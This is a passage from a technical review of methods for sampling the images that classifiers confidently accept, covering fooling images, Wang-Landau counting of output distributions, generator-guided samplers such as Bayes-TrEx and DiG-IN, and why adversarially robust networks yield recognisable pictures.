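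The recognisable horses and dogs come from the robust networks. To reach a confidence of 0.9, these images need stronger evidence for the class than most real horses and dogs provide, which may explain some of their clarity. A fairer test would stop each search at the confidence the network typically gives to photographs it classifies correctly. For ImageNet, Salvatore and colleagues lowered p0 to 0.8, but this is still above the usual confidence of robust networks and below that of ordinary networks, which are often at least 85% confident.

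The search also failed for two of the 180 combinations of network and class on CIFAR-10, "dog" in a network by Cui and colleagues and "horse" in a network by Bartoldson and colleagues. These are also the two classes that became recognisable in both of the more robust networks on display. The clearest regions may be the hardest to reach from noise, in which case the missing samples would have been among the most interesting. With two failures this is only a guess, and trying a better optimiser might settle it.

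Salvatore and colleagues left out networks with masked gradients because sampling from them would have taken far more computation. In such networks the gradient does little to guide a search, although misleading images may be just as common. Their results therefore apply to networks with informative gradients. A method like SPOOF, which needs only the output probabilities, could be tried on networks with masked gradients.

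### How easy the images are to reach

These problems don't affect the basic finding that classifiers confidently assign many images to classes that no person would put them in. Gradient ascent from random noise succeeded for 178 of the 180 combinations of CIFAR-10 network and class. SPOOF, which doesn't use gradients, searched for an image for each of AlexNet's 1,000 classes in about 12 minutes and succeeded for 89% of them.

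Some of these images work on more than one network. Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterned images on one AlexNet and tested them on another that differed only in its random starting weights. On average, the two networks agreed on the label for 64.4% of the images. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different design, agreement fell to about 19%, still far above the 0.1% expected by chance. The nearly blank CLIP images hardly transfer, since only 1.1% of those made for one version matched the right text in a version that divides up the image differently. Patterns seem to exploit features that many networks learn, while scattered pixels seem to exploit quirks of a single network.

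The scattered pixels are also fragile. In a test on 64 of the ImageNet texts, Gupta and colleagues found that ordinary JPEG compression cut the success rate from 93.8% to 14.1%, and cropping away the outer tenth of the image cut it to 4.7%. An attacker could use such an image by submitting the exact file, but probably not by printing it and holding it up to a camera.

Developers can try to make a classifier resist fooling images by adding such images to its training data as an extra class. Nguyen and colleagues did this repeatedly for digits, evolving new fooling images against each retrained network. The fifteenth network still classified its fooling images with a median confidence of 99.15%. On ImageNet, a single round of retraining worked much better, cutting the median confidence for patterned images from 88.1% to 11.7%.

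The 2025 experiments were less encouraging, though Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network. For ResNet-50, retraining reduced the median confidence reached by the search through dense static from 79.51% to 2.60%. But SPOOF, with three times as many tries as before, still reached a median confidence of 99.72% starting from a black canvas.

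## What does a sampler that covers every output level find?

Gradient ascent and SPOOF can find images that a classifier accepts, but they cannot show how common such images are. Measuring that requires the output distribution, which is the number of possible images at each output value. Liu and colleagues used a counting method from physics to estimate this distribution for small digit classifiers. They found that an extremely small fraction of all possible images produce the outputs typical of real digits, and none of the images they inspected at those outputs looked like a digit.

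### The density of states

Physicists have a similar counting problem. In the Ising model, a simplified magnet, every site on a grid points up or down, and the energy depends on how many neighbouring pairs point the same way. A 50 by 50 grid has 2^2500 arrangements but only about 2,500 possible energies. The density of states is the number of arrangements at each energy.

Liu and colleagues treat an image as an arrangement and the classifier's output as its energy. If f(x) is the output for image x, the output distribution is

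ρ(z) = the number of images x in pixel space with f(x) = z,

where z in practice stands for a narrow bin of outputs. The counts are so large that it is easier to work with their logarithm, S(z) = ln ρ(z), which physicists call the entropy. Every possible image counts once, so the base measure is equal weight. Adding up ρ(z) over all outputs above the confidence threshold and dividing by the total number of images gives the share of pixel space that the class region fills.

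Random sampling is a poor way to estimate ρ(z). For example, a made-up classifier could take 5 by 5 images whose pixels are either black or white and output the number of white pixels. Of the 2^25, or 33,554,432, possible images, 5,200,300 have exactly 12 white pixels and only one has none, so random draws would produce the all-black image about once in 34 million tries. A computer can go through all of these images, but it can't do the same for MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels each, or about 10^1888 possible images. Random draws from those would only ever produce the most common outputs.

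### Wang-Landau sampling

Suppose we already knew ρ(z), the number of images at output z, and sampled each image with weight 1/ρ(z). The images at each output would then have a total weight of 1, so the sampler would visit all outputs equally often. In the made-up example, the all-black image would turn up as often as all 5,200,300 images with 12 white pixels combined.

Wang-Landau sampling learns these weights during the search. Landau and Wang, in *A new approach to Monte Carlo simulations in statistical physics*, describe the algorithm for magnets. For images, it works like this:

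1. Set the estimated count g(z) to 1 for every output bin, set the number of visits H(z) to 0, and set the update factor f to e, about 2.718.
2. Change the current image at random, for example in one pixel. If the output was z₁ before the change and is z₂ after it, accept the change with probability min(1, g(z₁)/g(z₂)).
3. Multiply g by f in the bin where the image now lies, and add 1 to H there. After a rejected change, this is the old bin.
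4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until H is roughly flat, meaning that no bin has fewer than a chosen percentage of the average number of visits.
5. Replace f by its square root, set H back to 0, keep g, and return to step 2. Stop when f is very close to 1, for example 1.00000001.

At first, the sampler spends most of its time at common outputs. Each visit raises g there, which makes the sampler more likely to move to rarer outputs. The early estimates are rough because every visit multiplies g by e (about 2.7). Later stages refine them by using smaller multipliers, and it takes 27 square roots to reduce the multiplier from e to 1.00000001. The result gives only the relative sizes of the bins, but the total number of possible images is known and fixes the scale.

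Landau and Wang tested the algorithm on a 50 by 50 Ising grid, whose exact density of states is known, and found an average relative error of 0.019% in the logarithm of the density of states. *Understanding and Improving the Wang-Landau Algorithm* proves that the algorithm converges and finds that the statistical error scales with the square root of ln f. But *On the non-convergence of the Wang-Landau algorithms with multiple random walkers* (2016) found that the error levelled off at a constant value, even when the histogram had to be 99.9% flat. A variant called the 1/t algorithm avoids this by shrinking the updates more slowly in the later stages.

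For image classifiers, a small leftover error hardly matters, because the counts differ by factors with hundreds of digits. Whether the sampler reaches every output level matters much more.

### Adding gradients

Liu and colleagues first tried the plain algorithm on a small convolutional network that distinguishes MNIST zeros from ones. The network has a single logit, which is positive for "one" and negative for "zero". After 60 million steps over about ten days, the sampler had covered only the logits from about −55 to −53. Changing random pixels in static nearly always gives more static, so the sampler rarely found images that the network scored differently.

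Their gradient Wang-Landau sampler keeps the counting scheme but chooses the changes more cleverly. It builds on Gibbs-with-Gradients, a sampler that uses the network's gradient to pick the pixels most worth changing. The aim is to move towards outputs with low estimated counts, so the proposals follow the gradient of −S(f(x)). By the chain rule, this is

−S′(f(x)) × ∇f(x),

where S′ is the slope of the estimated log-count. Because S exists only as a histogram, Liu and colleagues interpolate between its bins to obtain a slope. Where higher logits have lower counts, S′ is negative and the proposals raise the logit. Where lower logits have lower counts, the proposals reduce it.

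Gradients make some changes easier to propose than to undo, and this would distort the counts. The sampler therefore accepts a move from x to x′ with probability

min(1, exp(S(f(x)) − S(f(x′))) × q(x|x′)/q(x′|x)),

where q(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. The first factor is the Wang-Landau rule from step 2, and the second corrects for the lopsided proposals. Gradient ascent has no such correction.

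The new sampler covered the logits from −55 to 18 within two rounds of updates, but Liu and colleagues do not prove that it converges. Both of its components have convergence guarantees, but these don't automatically apply to the combination.

### What the digit classifiers accept

To check the sampler, Liu and colleagues cropped and shrank MNIST zeros and ones to 5 by 5 black-and-white images and trained a network that reached 99.7% accuracy on them. They then ran all 2^25 possible images through the network to get the true output distribution, and the sampler's estimate matched it almost exactly. Most images had logits around −5, so the network classified them as zeros. The sampled images with positive logits had white pixels in the centre, like a one, and those with very negative logits had black pixels there, like the hole in a zero.

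The network for full-size digits had a test accuracy of 97.8%. It gave real test digits logits between −20 and 12, but it gave most possible images logits around −55. That corresponds to a probability of about 10^-24 for "one", so the network labels typical static "zero" with more confidence than it does any real zero in the test set.

The estimated number of images falls steadily as the logit rises. Images with a logit of −20 were rarer than those around −55 by a factor of e^2000, or about 10^869. If this is roughly right, the class region for "one" fills less than one part in 10^869 of pixel space and the region for "zero" fills nearly all the rest, although people would say that almost no possible image shows either digit.

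Liu and colleagues report that images with a logit of 18, just above the range of the real digits, are rarer than images with logits around −55 by a factor of e^5500. This can't be right, because there are only 256^784, or about e^4347, possible images, and the counts at two logits can't differ by a larger factor than that. (This is the report's own check.) The sampler may not have converged by the fifth round, when the estimate was made, or the gradient proposals may have biased the counts. The 5 by 5 test could not have exposed such a large error, because its counts can differ by a factor of at most e^17. The steep fall in the counts is plausible, but the exact exponents are not reliable.

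Liu and colleagues also inspected the images, collecting 200 from each group of five logits, at least 50,000 pixel changes apart to avoid near copies. They found no recognisable digit among the hundreds they examined, even at the logits of real digits. This shows that digits aren't common at those outputs, though a few hundred images can't rule out rare ones.

The samples did have a pattern, with black backgrounds becoming more common as the logit rose. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network relies heavily on the background. Ones have less white in them than zeros, so a dark image is a little more like a one. The network also receives each of the 256 brightness levels as a separate on-off signal, which may add to the effect. This encoding doesn't show that level 1 is almost as dark as level 0, and since exact black fills the background of MNIST digits, the network could easily learn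 to treat it as a special signal. A network that receives brightness as an ordinary number might give different samples.

A larger network, ResNet-18, classified every test digit correctly, but its output distribution was harder to estimate. The sampler found logits from about −220 to −33, and then the counts dropped sharply. Liu and colleagues ran the sampler separately from −30 to 20 and found similar pixel patterns with noisier edges. Because this run had not converged, they draw no conclusions about how many images produce each output.

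### From counts to precision and recall

A researcher who knows how many images lie at each output can also estimate how many of them people would accept. This is the purpose of *OMNIINPUT*, first released in December 2023. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data*, a revised version of the same paper, set out the formulas. People score the sampled images from 0 (nothing like the class) to 1 (a good example of it), and the average score in an output bin is r(z). For a classifier whose output rises with the class probability, the precision above a threshold λ is

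precision(λ) = Σ r(z)ρ(z) / Σ ρ(z),

with both sums running over all bins with z ≥ λ. This is the share of accepted images that people also accept. Recall is the share of all good examples that the classifier accepts. Nobody knows how many good examples exist in pixel space, but the number is the same for every threshold and every classifier, so the top sum, Σ r(z)ρ(z), is enough to compare recall.

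Suppose only two bins lie above the threshold. The bin at logit 5 holds 10^300 images with an average score of 0.01, and the bin at logit 10 holds 10^100 images with an average score of 0.95. The plain average of the two scores is 0.48. But the precision is

(0.01 × 10^300 + 0.95 × 10^100) / (10^300 + 10^100),

which is 0.01 to almost 200 decimal places. The second bin might as well not exist. Raising the threshold to 10 lifts the precision to 0.95 but cuts the recall by a factor of about 10^198.

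The most populous bin above the threshold therefore determines the precision. In the zero-or-one network, the counts fall by a factor of e^2000 between logits of −55 and −20, or about 10^25 per logit. If counts fall this steeply, the most populous bin is always the one just above the threshold, so the precision at a confidence of 0.9 is in effect the human score of images whose confidence is barely above 0.9.

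Recall is much harder to estimate. If people see 200 images from the bin at logit 5 and accept none, they record a score of 0. But if the true score were 10^-190, that bin would still contain 10^110 good images, far more than all the images in the bin at logit 10. No feasible number of human scores could distinguish 10^-190 from 0, so recall comparisons are trustworthy only where the bins that largely determine recall contain a noticeable share of good images.

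### What different networks prefer

Liu and colleagues applied the method to four networks for MNIST digits: the small convolutional network, a network with a single hidden layer, a ResNet trained with noise, and a ResNet trained as a generative model of ones. All four looked excellent in an ordinary test, where their AUROC (the chance that a random image of a one scores higher than a random image of a zero) was between 99.76% and 100%.

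Their samples were much less alike. Some networks tended to produce dark backgrounds and others inverted zeros, while those trained with noise produced noisy images that people could still recognise as digits. The samples therefore showed differences that the ordinary test had not. It makes sense that training with noise helps, because a network that has learned to find digits in noisy images has had to rely on more than a clean black background, and noisy digits vastly outnumber clean ones when every image counts equally.

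Tests on other kinds of images ranked the networks inconsistently. When the images to reject were Japanese characters, the small convolutional network had a higher AUROC than the single-layer network (99.31% against 98.62%). When they were pictures of clothing, the single-layer network scored higher (99.93% against 99.88%). *OMNIINPUT* avoids this choice of test set, but its ranking depends on equal weighting, which favours networks that handle noise well.

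The single-layer network shows how much the method depends on human scorers. People gave its samples an average score of 0.73 at a logit of 17, 0.48 at 14, and about 0.2 between −19 and −22. Liu and colleagues compared these scores with the Fréchet inception distance, a standard automatic measure of how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. By that measure, the samples at −22 were better than those at 17, with distances of 405 and 434.

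Liu and colleagues also tried colour photographs, using ResNets that reached 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 62% on CIFAR-100. They sampled the logarithm of a class probability, which is 0 at full confidence, instead of a logit. The samples near 0 were unrecognisable, and the precision was 0. Unlike with the digits, the output distribution was high near full confidence, so many meaningless images share the outputs of real photographs. A ten-class network may thus have class regions that fill much more of pixel space than the region for "one" did. But the evidence for the exact counts is weaker than it was for the 5 by 5 images, because no one can check them by enumeration. To cover the outputs faster, the sampler for these experiments changes many pixels at once and sweeps up to the highest known output and back down, which they describe as heuristic fixes.

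### From images to text

The revised version of *OMNIINPUT* applies the method to language models, which assign a probability to a piece of text. The output z is the negative log-likelihood, which is low when that probability is high. Liu and colleagues first checked the method on a small model trained to produce eight digits whose sum is divisible by 30. There are only 10^8 eight-digit sequences, and the sampled counts came very close to the exact counts from full enumeration.

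The sampling method, parallel tempering, is also different. It runs several copies of a sampler, each drawing inputs in proportion to exp(g(x)/T), where g(x) is the log-probability and T is a temperature. Copies with a high T move freely, and exchanges with them help the low-T copies escape from places where they would get stuck. Dividing each copy's counts by exp(g(x)/T) corrects for the weighting and recovers the output distribution. *Enhancing Gradient-based Discrete Sampling via Parallel Tempering* (2025) combines parallel tempering with a gradient-based sampler for discrete inputs, which include digital images.

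With real language models, Liu and colleagues limit the analysis to a range of fairly low negative log-likelihoods instead of covering every possible input, because most sequences of words are gibberish. *Model-diff* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) restricts its inputs in the same way when comparing two language models, and counts all the text within the range equally. This changes the base measure, since equal weight now applies only to text to which a model assigns fairly high probability, and that text depends on the model used.

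People found most of the text sampled from two GPT-2 models understandable when it was 25 tokens (words or parts of words) long, but little of it at 100 tokens. The text to which GPT-2 small assigned the highest probability was no better, since it just repeated words.

A text classifier gave results much like those for images. DistilBERT, fine-tuned to tell positive from negative film reviews, was 91% accurate. One of the ten-token inputs it rated as strongly positive contained the words "brave searing vivid nbl restoring uploaded sleeps loyalists". The classifier seems to respond to positive words even when they don't form a sentence.

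### Samplers that may scale further

Gradient Wang-Landau sampling has to visit rare outputs repeatedly to flatten its histogram. Someone who only wants the size of a class region and a set of images from it can instead use adaptive multilevel splitting, as Webb, Rainforth and colleagues did in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). This method approaches the region in stages. It draws, say, 10,000 images from the base measure and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores for the target label. It copies these until there are 10,000 again and changes each copy at random many times, rejecting any change that lowers its score below the lowest score among the 1,000 kept. Then it repeats the selection.

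Each stage keeps about one image in ten, so after k stages the estimated probability is about 10^-k. Once all the images are inside the class region, they approximate a representative sample of it, because the random changes follow the stated base measure.

Webb and colleagues used this method to estimate what fraction of a small box around a real image a network misclassifies. They tested networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the CIFAR-100 network had about two million parameters. Their estimates agreed with random sampling wherever misclassifications were common enough for random sampling to measure. The box can be enlarged to fill all of pixel space, so the same method could estimate the size of a class region.

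But class regions may be far smaller than the sets Webb and colleagues measured. In one experiment they treated any probability below e^-250 as zero. Reaching e^-2000 would take about 870 stages. With 10,000 images and 1,000 random changes per image, settings they used for MNIST, that means almost nine billion runs of the network. That many runs is feasible for a small network but would take a lot of compute for a large one, and CIFAR-10 needed more changes per stage than MNIST for similar accuracy.

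Webb and colleagues suggested using gradients to make the random changes more efficient. Parulekar and Liu (2026) do this for small language models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They sample the models' internal activations instead of the input text, because searches through the text often found no examples and returned an estimate of zero. Gradients are easy to use with activations, but the estimate then depends on how well a fitted distribution describes the activations that real inputs produce. The probabilities they estimate are between 10^-9 and 10^-5, far larger than the share of pixel space that the "one" region seems to fill.

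*Quenched Ensemble Sampling* (Yallup, 2026) addresses sudden drops in the density of states, which may be what the sampler encountered in ResNet-18 near −33. The method is related to nested sampling, which moves a group of samples to lower energies in steps and keeps them from going back above the current limit. Gradients are hard to use with such a strict limit, so Yallup instead uses a force that pushes samples away from it. The method crossed abrupt drops in artificial test cases and in a high-dimensional model from physics. One could apply it to a class region by using the negative logit as the energy, and the samples would then move towards higher confidence.

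## What appears when samples must look realistic?

When a sampler weights every possible image equally, almost none of its samples are recognisable, even if the classifier labels photographs well. A developer may want to know only which pictures that a camera could plausibly take would be confidently classified as a cat. Sampling those pictures requires an image prior, a generator or penalty that keeps the sampler close to realistic images. Samplers with an image prior have found errors that test sets missed. But the prior also affects how the samples look, and it can be hard to separate its effect from the classifier's.

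### One gradient for realism and one for the class

By Bayes' rule, the density of images of class c is proportional to p(x)p(c|x), so the gradient of its logarithm is a sum of two parts. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, use both in the update

x_{t+1} = x_t + ε₁∇ln p(x_t) + ε₂∇ln p(c|x_t) + ε₃n_t,

where n_t is fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The first gradient comes from the image prior and makes the image look more like a photograph of any kind. The second comes from the classifier and raises its confidence in class c. The noise keeps the sampler from settling on a single picture. This is a form of Langevin sampling. With ε₁ and ε₃ at zero, it becomes the plain gradient ascent that finds fooling images.

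The multipliers determine what the samples represent. If ε₁ and ε₂ both equal a small number ε, and ε₃ is √(2ε), a long run approximately follows p(x|c). Making ε₂ alone 100 times larger in effect raises p(c|x) to the 100th power. The preference for an image at 0.99 confidence over one at 0.90 then grows from a factor of 1.1 to about 14,000. For their best pictures, Nguyen and colleagues used multipliers of 0.00001 for the prior, 1 for the classifier and 10^-17 for the noise. With these settings, the method is practically a gradient search, so the share of their pictures that show a feature is a poor guide to how common that feature is among realistic images of the class.

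No one has a formula for p(x), but the sampler uses only the gradient of log p(x). Nguyen and colleagues estimate this gradient with a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise from images. If R(x) is the denoised version of x and σ² is the variance of the training noise, the gradient is approximately (R(x) − x)/σ². The change the network makes to clean up an image therefore points toward more probable images.

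### Searching a generator's inputs

This sampler modelled photographs poorly and moved slowly on raw pixels. Nguyen and colleagues therefore searched the inputs of an image generator, a network that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a picture. At each step, they ran the code through the generator and the picture through the classifier, then used the gradient through both networks to update the code. A small change to the code can alter a whole object, whereas a pixel search changes each pixel separately. The generator had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from activations inside AlexNet, so it tends to produce pictures that look like photographs.

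*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) presented an earlier sampler of this kind, which constrained the code only crudely. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it repeatedly produced close-ups of a single plant against a green background. A learned prior on the codes made the pictures more varied.

A renderer can replace the generator, so that the researcher knows exactly what each image contains and can change one property at a time. In *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks*, Booth, Shah and colleagues (2020) drew a triangle on top of a rectangle and varied the triangle's height and the rectangle's width and height. A short triangle on a wide rectangle looks like a house, and a tall triangle on a slim one looks like a rocket. They trained a classifier that told the two apart with 97.3% accuracy,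 then searched the three dimensions for images that were ambiguous to the classifier. Most of these images had in-between proportions or extreme ones, such as a very low rectangle.

### Sampling at a chosen confidence

Bayes-TrEx, the later method by Booth and colleagues, searches for realistic images for which the classifier gives a target confidence, such as a probability of 1 for "coat", or 0.5 each for "1" and "7".

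No sampler can use such a target exactly. The images that score exactly 0.5 for both digits normally form a surface with no volume, so a random walk will practically never land on it. A softmax never reaches 1, so no image meets the first target. Gradients don't help, because the weight and its gradient are both zero at every image off the target.

Booth and colleagues therefore widen the target by giving partial weight to near misses. For a single class, the weight of an image is

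p(x) × exp(−(f(x) − p*)² / (2σ²)),

where f(x) is the classifier's confidence, p* is the target and σ is 0.05. With a target of 1, an image at 0.95 keeps 61% of the full weight, one at 0.90 keeps 14%, and one at 0.80 keeps 0.03%. The result resembles a class region with a soft edge around 0.9. A smaller σ follows the target more closely but makes sampling harder, while a larger one lets the samples drift back towards ordinary draws from p(x).

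The sampler then moves through the inputs of a renderer or generator. For rendered scenes, the input is a list of objects with properties such as position and colour. The renderer provides no gradient, so the sampler proposes random changes to the list and tends to accept those that raise the weight. For MNIST digits and small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), Booth and colleagues used generators with only five input numbers and a sampler that follows gradients. They stopped after 500 steps for scenes and 2,000 for the other images, based on how much computation was needed and how well the sampler seemed to work. They had no test for whether a run had covered the whole target.

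### Finding an error and removing its cause

The scenes come from CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders. To find mistakes, Booth and colleagues removed spheres from the distribution and sampled scenes that the classifier labeled "one sphere" with high confidence. One scene had only cylinders and cubes, but the classifier gave "one sphere" a probability of 97.1%. A saliency map, which shows the pixels that most affect the output, highlighted a small red cylinder. Removing that cylinder reduced the probability to 0.1%.

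Another scene had three cylinders and two spheres, but the classifier was 93.5% confident that it contained one cube. Booth and colleagues removed each object in turn. Removing a red metal cylinder at the front had the largest effect, lowering the confidence to 29.0%.

These edits give strong evidence of what caused the error in each scene. They don't show how often red cylinders cause such errors, but adding the same cylinder to many other scenes could test that. Mistakes were also common, since the classifier was only about 60% accurate. Sampling was useful for finding confident mistakes of a chosen kind. Among 15,000 test images, Booth and colleagues found at most 15 confident mistakes for any of the targets they checked, and none in which the classifier wrongly detected two cylinders. Bayes-TrEx produced some mistakes of that last kind, although its samples for that target averaged only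 0.545 confidence.

For digits, the test set was even less useful. The classifier confidently assigned 84 of the 10,000 test images to a class that differed from their label, but 60 of these images were mislabeled.

Booth and colleagues also used Bayes-TrEx to compare a digit classifier trained on house numbers with a version adapted to handwriting. Adaptation raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 61% to 71%. But among generated digits that each classifier labelled with high confidence, the original was right 80% of the time and the adapted version 72%. They conclude that adaptation made the classifier overconfident. However, they labelled only 100 images per classifier, so the eight-point gap could be chance.

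### The generator changes the answer

The samples found near class boundaries depend on the generator. Booth and colleagues first used a variational autoencoder (VAE), which tends to produce blurry images, and found ambiguous images for 38 of the 45 pairs of digits. By comparison, the classifier gave only 12 test images, covering 10 pairs, probabilities between 40% and 60% for two digits. In samples from "8" to "9", the lower loop gradually shrank to a stroke, which is how a person might describe the difference between the two digits.

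They then switched to a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces sharper images. Its images had a Fréchet distance of 11.83 from real digits, compared with 72.33 for the VAE's. With the GAN, the sampler rarely found ambiguous images. Either the GAN made sampling harder, or few sharp digits were ambiguous to the classifier.

To find out, Booth and colleagues trained a new classifier to split its probability equally between the correct digit and the next one. With the same GAN, the sampler found ambiguous images for all ten neighbouring pairs. The researchers concluded that the original classifier is rarely undecided about sharp digits. This is plausible, but the test was easy because every ordinary 0 is ambiguous between 0 and 1 for the new classifier, so the target is a large part of the distribution. The sampler might still miss a thin band of ambiguous images. Either way, the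 original classifier would have seemed undecided far more often to someone using only the VAE than to someone using only the GAN.

### Sampling for variety

A sampler can also aim for variety. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán look for images that differ as much as possible within a chosen logit range. They maximise

Σ ‖E(G(c_i)) − E(G(c_j))‖²

over all pairs of codes c_i and c_j, while keeping every image's logit in the range. G is the generator from *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, and E is the part of AlexNet that turns an image into 4,096 features. Comparing features makes the distance less sensitive to small changes in pixels.

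Optimising 500 images together would take too much memory, so the method finds ten images in the range, pushes them apart one gradient step at a time, and saves the new images that are still in the range. About 85 steps yield the other 490.

For AlexNet's "volcano" class, images with higher logits had more lava and smoke. Some samples showed lava flowing through water but no volcano, which suggests that lava alone can produce a high logit, though not necessarily a high probability.

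The average distance between Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán's volcano samples was 5.58, compared with 4.82 for samples from *Plug & Play Generative Networks*. This is a weak test, since their sampler is designed to increase that distance. Pushing images apart also favours unusual ones, so the samples show the range of images the network accepts but not which are typical.

### Diffusion models

Newer methods use diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* that a classifier can guide this process through the same sum of two gradients. The diffusion model supplies the gradient of ln p(x), and the classifier supplies that of ln p(c|x). However, ordinary classifiers are unreliable on the noisy intermediate pictures. Oueslati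 and colleagues solve this by building a classifier into the diffusion model, but their pictures then explain the new classifier rather than an existing one.

*DiG-IN* works with any existing classifier because the classifier receives only finished images. It treats the whole diffusion process as one function of the starting noise and the text instructions, and adjusts both by following the gradient. It found that a version of CLIP labels waffles as "waffle iron" and a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". Real photographs of the same things, retrieved from a large web collection, caused the same errors.

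*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for the words of an image prompt instead. A language model fills in the blanks of a fixed sentence, Stable Diffusion draws the result, and the classifier scores the picture. The gradient of that score runs back through all three networks to a set of numbers that influence the choice of words. Another model then uses captions of the successful pictures to write a report on the cues the classifier seems to rely on. The words make the result easier to interpret, but the search may miss a cue that has no short name.

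Carnemolla and colleagues asked 100 people to compare pictures from *DEXTER* and an earlier diffusion method, DiffExplainer, with heat maps of what the classifier attends to in real images. People more often saw a similarity in meaning or context for *DEXTER*'s pictures, and in shape, texture or colour for DiffExplainer's. "No similarity" was a less common answer for *DEXTER*. The two sets of answers differed significantly (p = 0.032). The comparison relies on the heat maps being accurate, and the study doesn't test whether the pictures help people predict the classifier's mistakes.

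### Separating the classifier from the generator

Generated pictures of lawn mowers often include grass. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues take this as evidence that the classifier has learned to look for grass. But photographs of lawn mowers usually show grass too, so a generator trained on photographs might draw it even if the classifier ignored it. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a powerful image prior may make misleading pictures more likely.

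Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested this in 2016. They trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of them. To make the altered copies, they cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled the quarters for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the photographs for the third. They used the same generator throughout, and the pictures for the altered classes came out cut up, miscoloured or blurred, while those for the ordinary classes often looked normal. The classifier therefore influences the pictures. But the test covers only these large, uniform changes, and it can't show whether the grass comes from the classifier.

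The three networks also had the same architecture as the one whose activations the generator had learned to turn into pictures. The pictures were worse for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, which have different architectures. A poor picture may therefore result from a mismatch between the generator and the network, so it is risky to compare classifiers by the quality of their pictures.

A better comparison keeps the starting picture fixed. In one experiment, *DiG-IN* started from Stable Diffusion pictures and altered them to raise an adversarially trained network's confidence while lowering a standard network's. The objects kept their shapes but lost most of their texture. Both networks had usually recognised the original pictures, so the change reflects a difference between the networks, although the generator still limits which changes are possible.

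Generated samples cannot reveal a classifier's errors on images that the generator cannot produce. A generator that produces only photographic images, for example, will miss the images of static and the nearly black images that some networks confidently classify. Finding no errors in the samples is therefore no evidence that the classifier is safe from attackers, who can use unrealistic images.

In return, the errors these samplers find are more likely to occur in use, and researchers can check them without relying on the generator. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe a search for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The search returned images of branches with no birds. They then tested for the same error by editing the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network still reported a bird.

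*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that can run such checks. It generates images, edits them by text instruction and measures how the classifier's confidence changes. An editing model may also alter parts of the image it wasn't meant to change, and those alterations could be what changes the confidence. A renderer avoids this problem because it can remove one cylinder and leave every other object in place.

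## Do recognisable samples show human-like perception?

An image generator can make samples look realistic whatever classifier it is paired with. But some classifiers yield recognisable pictures without a generator, through the same kind of gradient search that produces images resembling static with other classifiers. These classifiers may have learned to recognise objects by the features people use.

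### Pictures from adversarially trained classifiers

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) obtained such pictures from adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks. For a chosen class, they sample a starting image and take 60 gradient steps to raise the class probability, without a generator or smoothness penalty. On ImageNet, this produces recognisable animals and objects, although the network labels only 45% of photographs correctly. The same procedure turns horses into zebras, apples into oranges and rough sketches of animals into detailed pictures.

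The pictures had an inception score of 259.0, against 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. This score is high when another network classifies the images confidently and they cover many classes. But the pictures' Fréchet distance from real photographs was 36.0, far worse than BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that the pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which often affect other networks too. The high inception score may partly reflect features that raise classifiers' confidence without making the pictures more realistic.

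Still, the classifier's gradient must supply much of what makes a zebra picture look like a zebra, because nothing else in the procedure adds stripes. Salvatore and colleagues, searching from noise, also found that recognisable samples become more common as robust accuracy rises. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, review evidence from experiments on people and animals. Images optimised to change the internal activity of robust networks also affect human judgements and activity in the visual cortex of monkeys. In an earlier experiment that compared robust and ordinary networks on digits and CIFAR-10 classes, people tended to agree with the robust network rather than the ordinary one.

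But the starting image accounts for some of the quality. Santurkar and colleagues fit a multivariate normal distribution to the training photographs of each class and draw the starting image from that instead of from uniform noise, so it already has roughly the colours, layout and smoothness of the class. They also run all 60 steps, whereas a search that stops at the first image above 0.9 may end long before that. On CIFAR-10, 60 steps of length 0.5 can move an image by up to 30, which is more than the typical distance of about 22.6 between two random static images.

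Grathwohl and colleagues took an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from the same group and, starting from noise, searched for images to which it gave a "car" probability above 0.9. They describe the results as somewhat structured but unrealistic. The contrast with the 2019 pictures suggests that where the search starts and how long it runs affect the images a good deal, even for a robust network.

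### Why robustness changes the gradient

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the pictures by where the gradient points. From any photograph, a few directions in pixel space lead to other realistic images, such as one with a darker sky. Nearly all others add something like static. The realistic images form the "data manifold", so a small change that keeps the image realistic is on-manifold, and a change at right angles to all such changes is off-manifold.

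Let g be the gradient of the class probability at a photograph, and let g_off be its off-manifold part. Adding a little random noise u changes the probability by about g·u. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the average squared change is σ²‖g‖². If we keep only the off-manifold part of the noise, the average becomes σ²‖g_off‖². Dividing the second by the first gives

‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖².

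In the limit of very small noise, the share of the network's sensitivity that remains when the noise is purely off-manifold thus equals the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold. This is the main theorem. It implies that a network that is mostly insensitive to unrealistic noise has a gradient made mostly of realistic changes.

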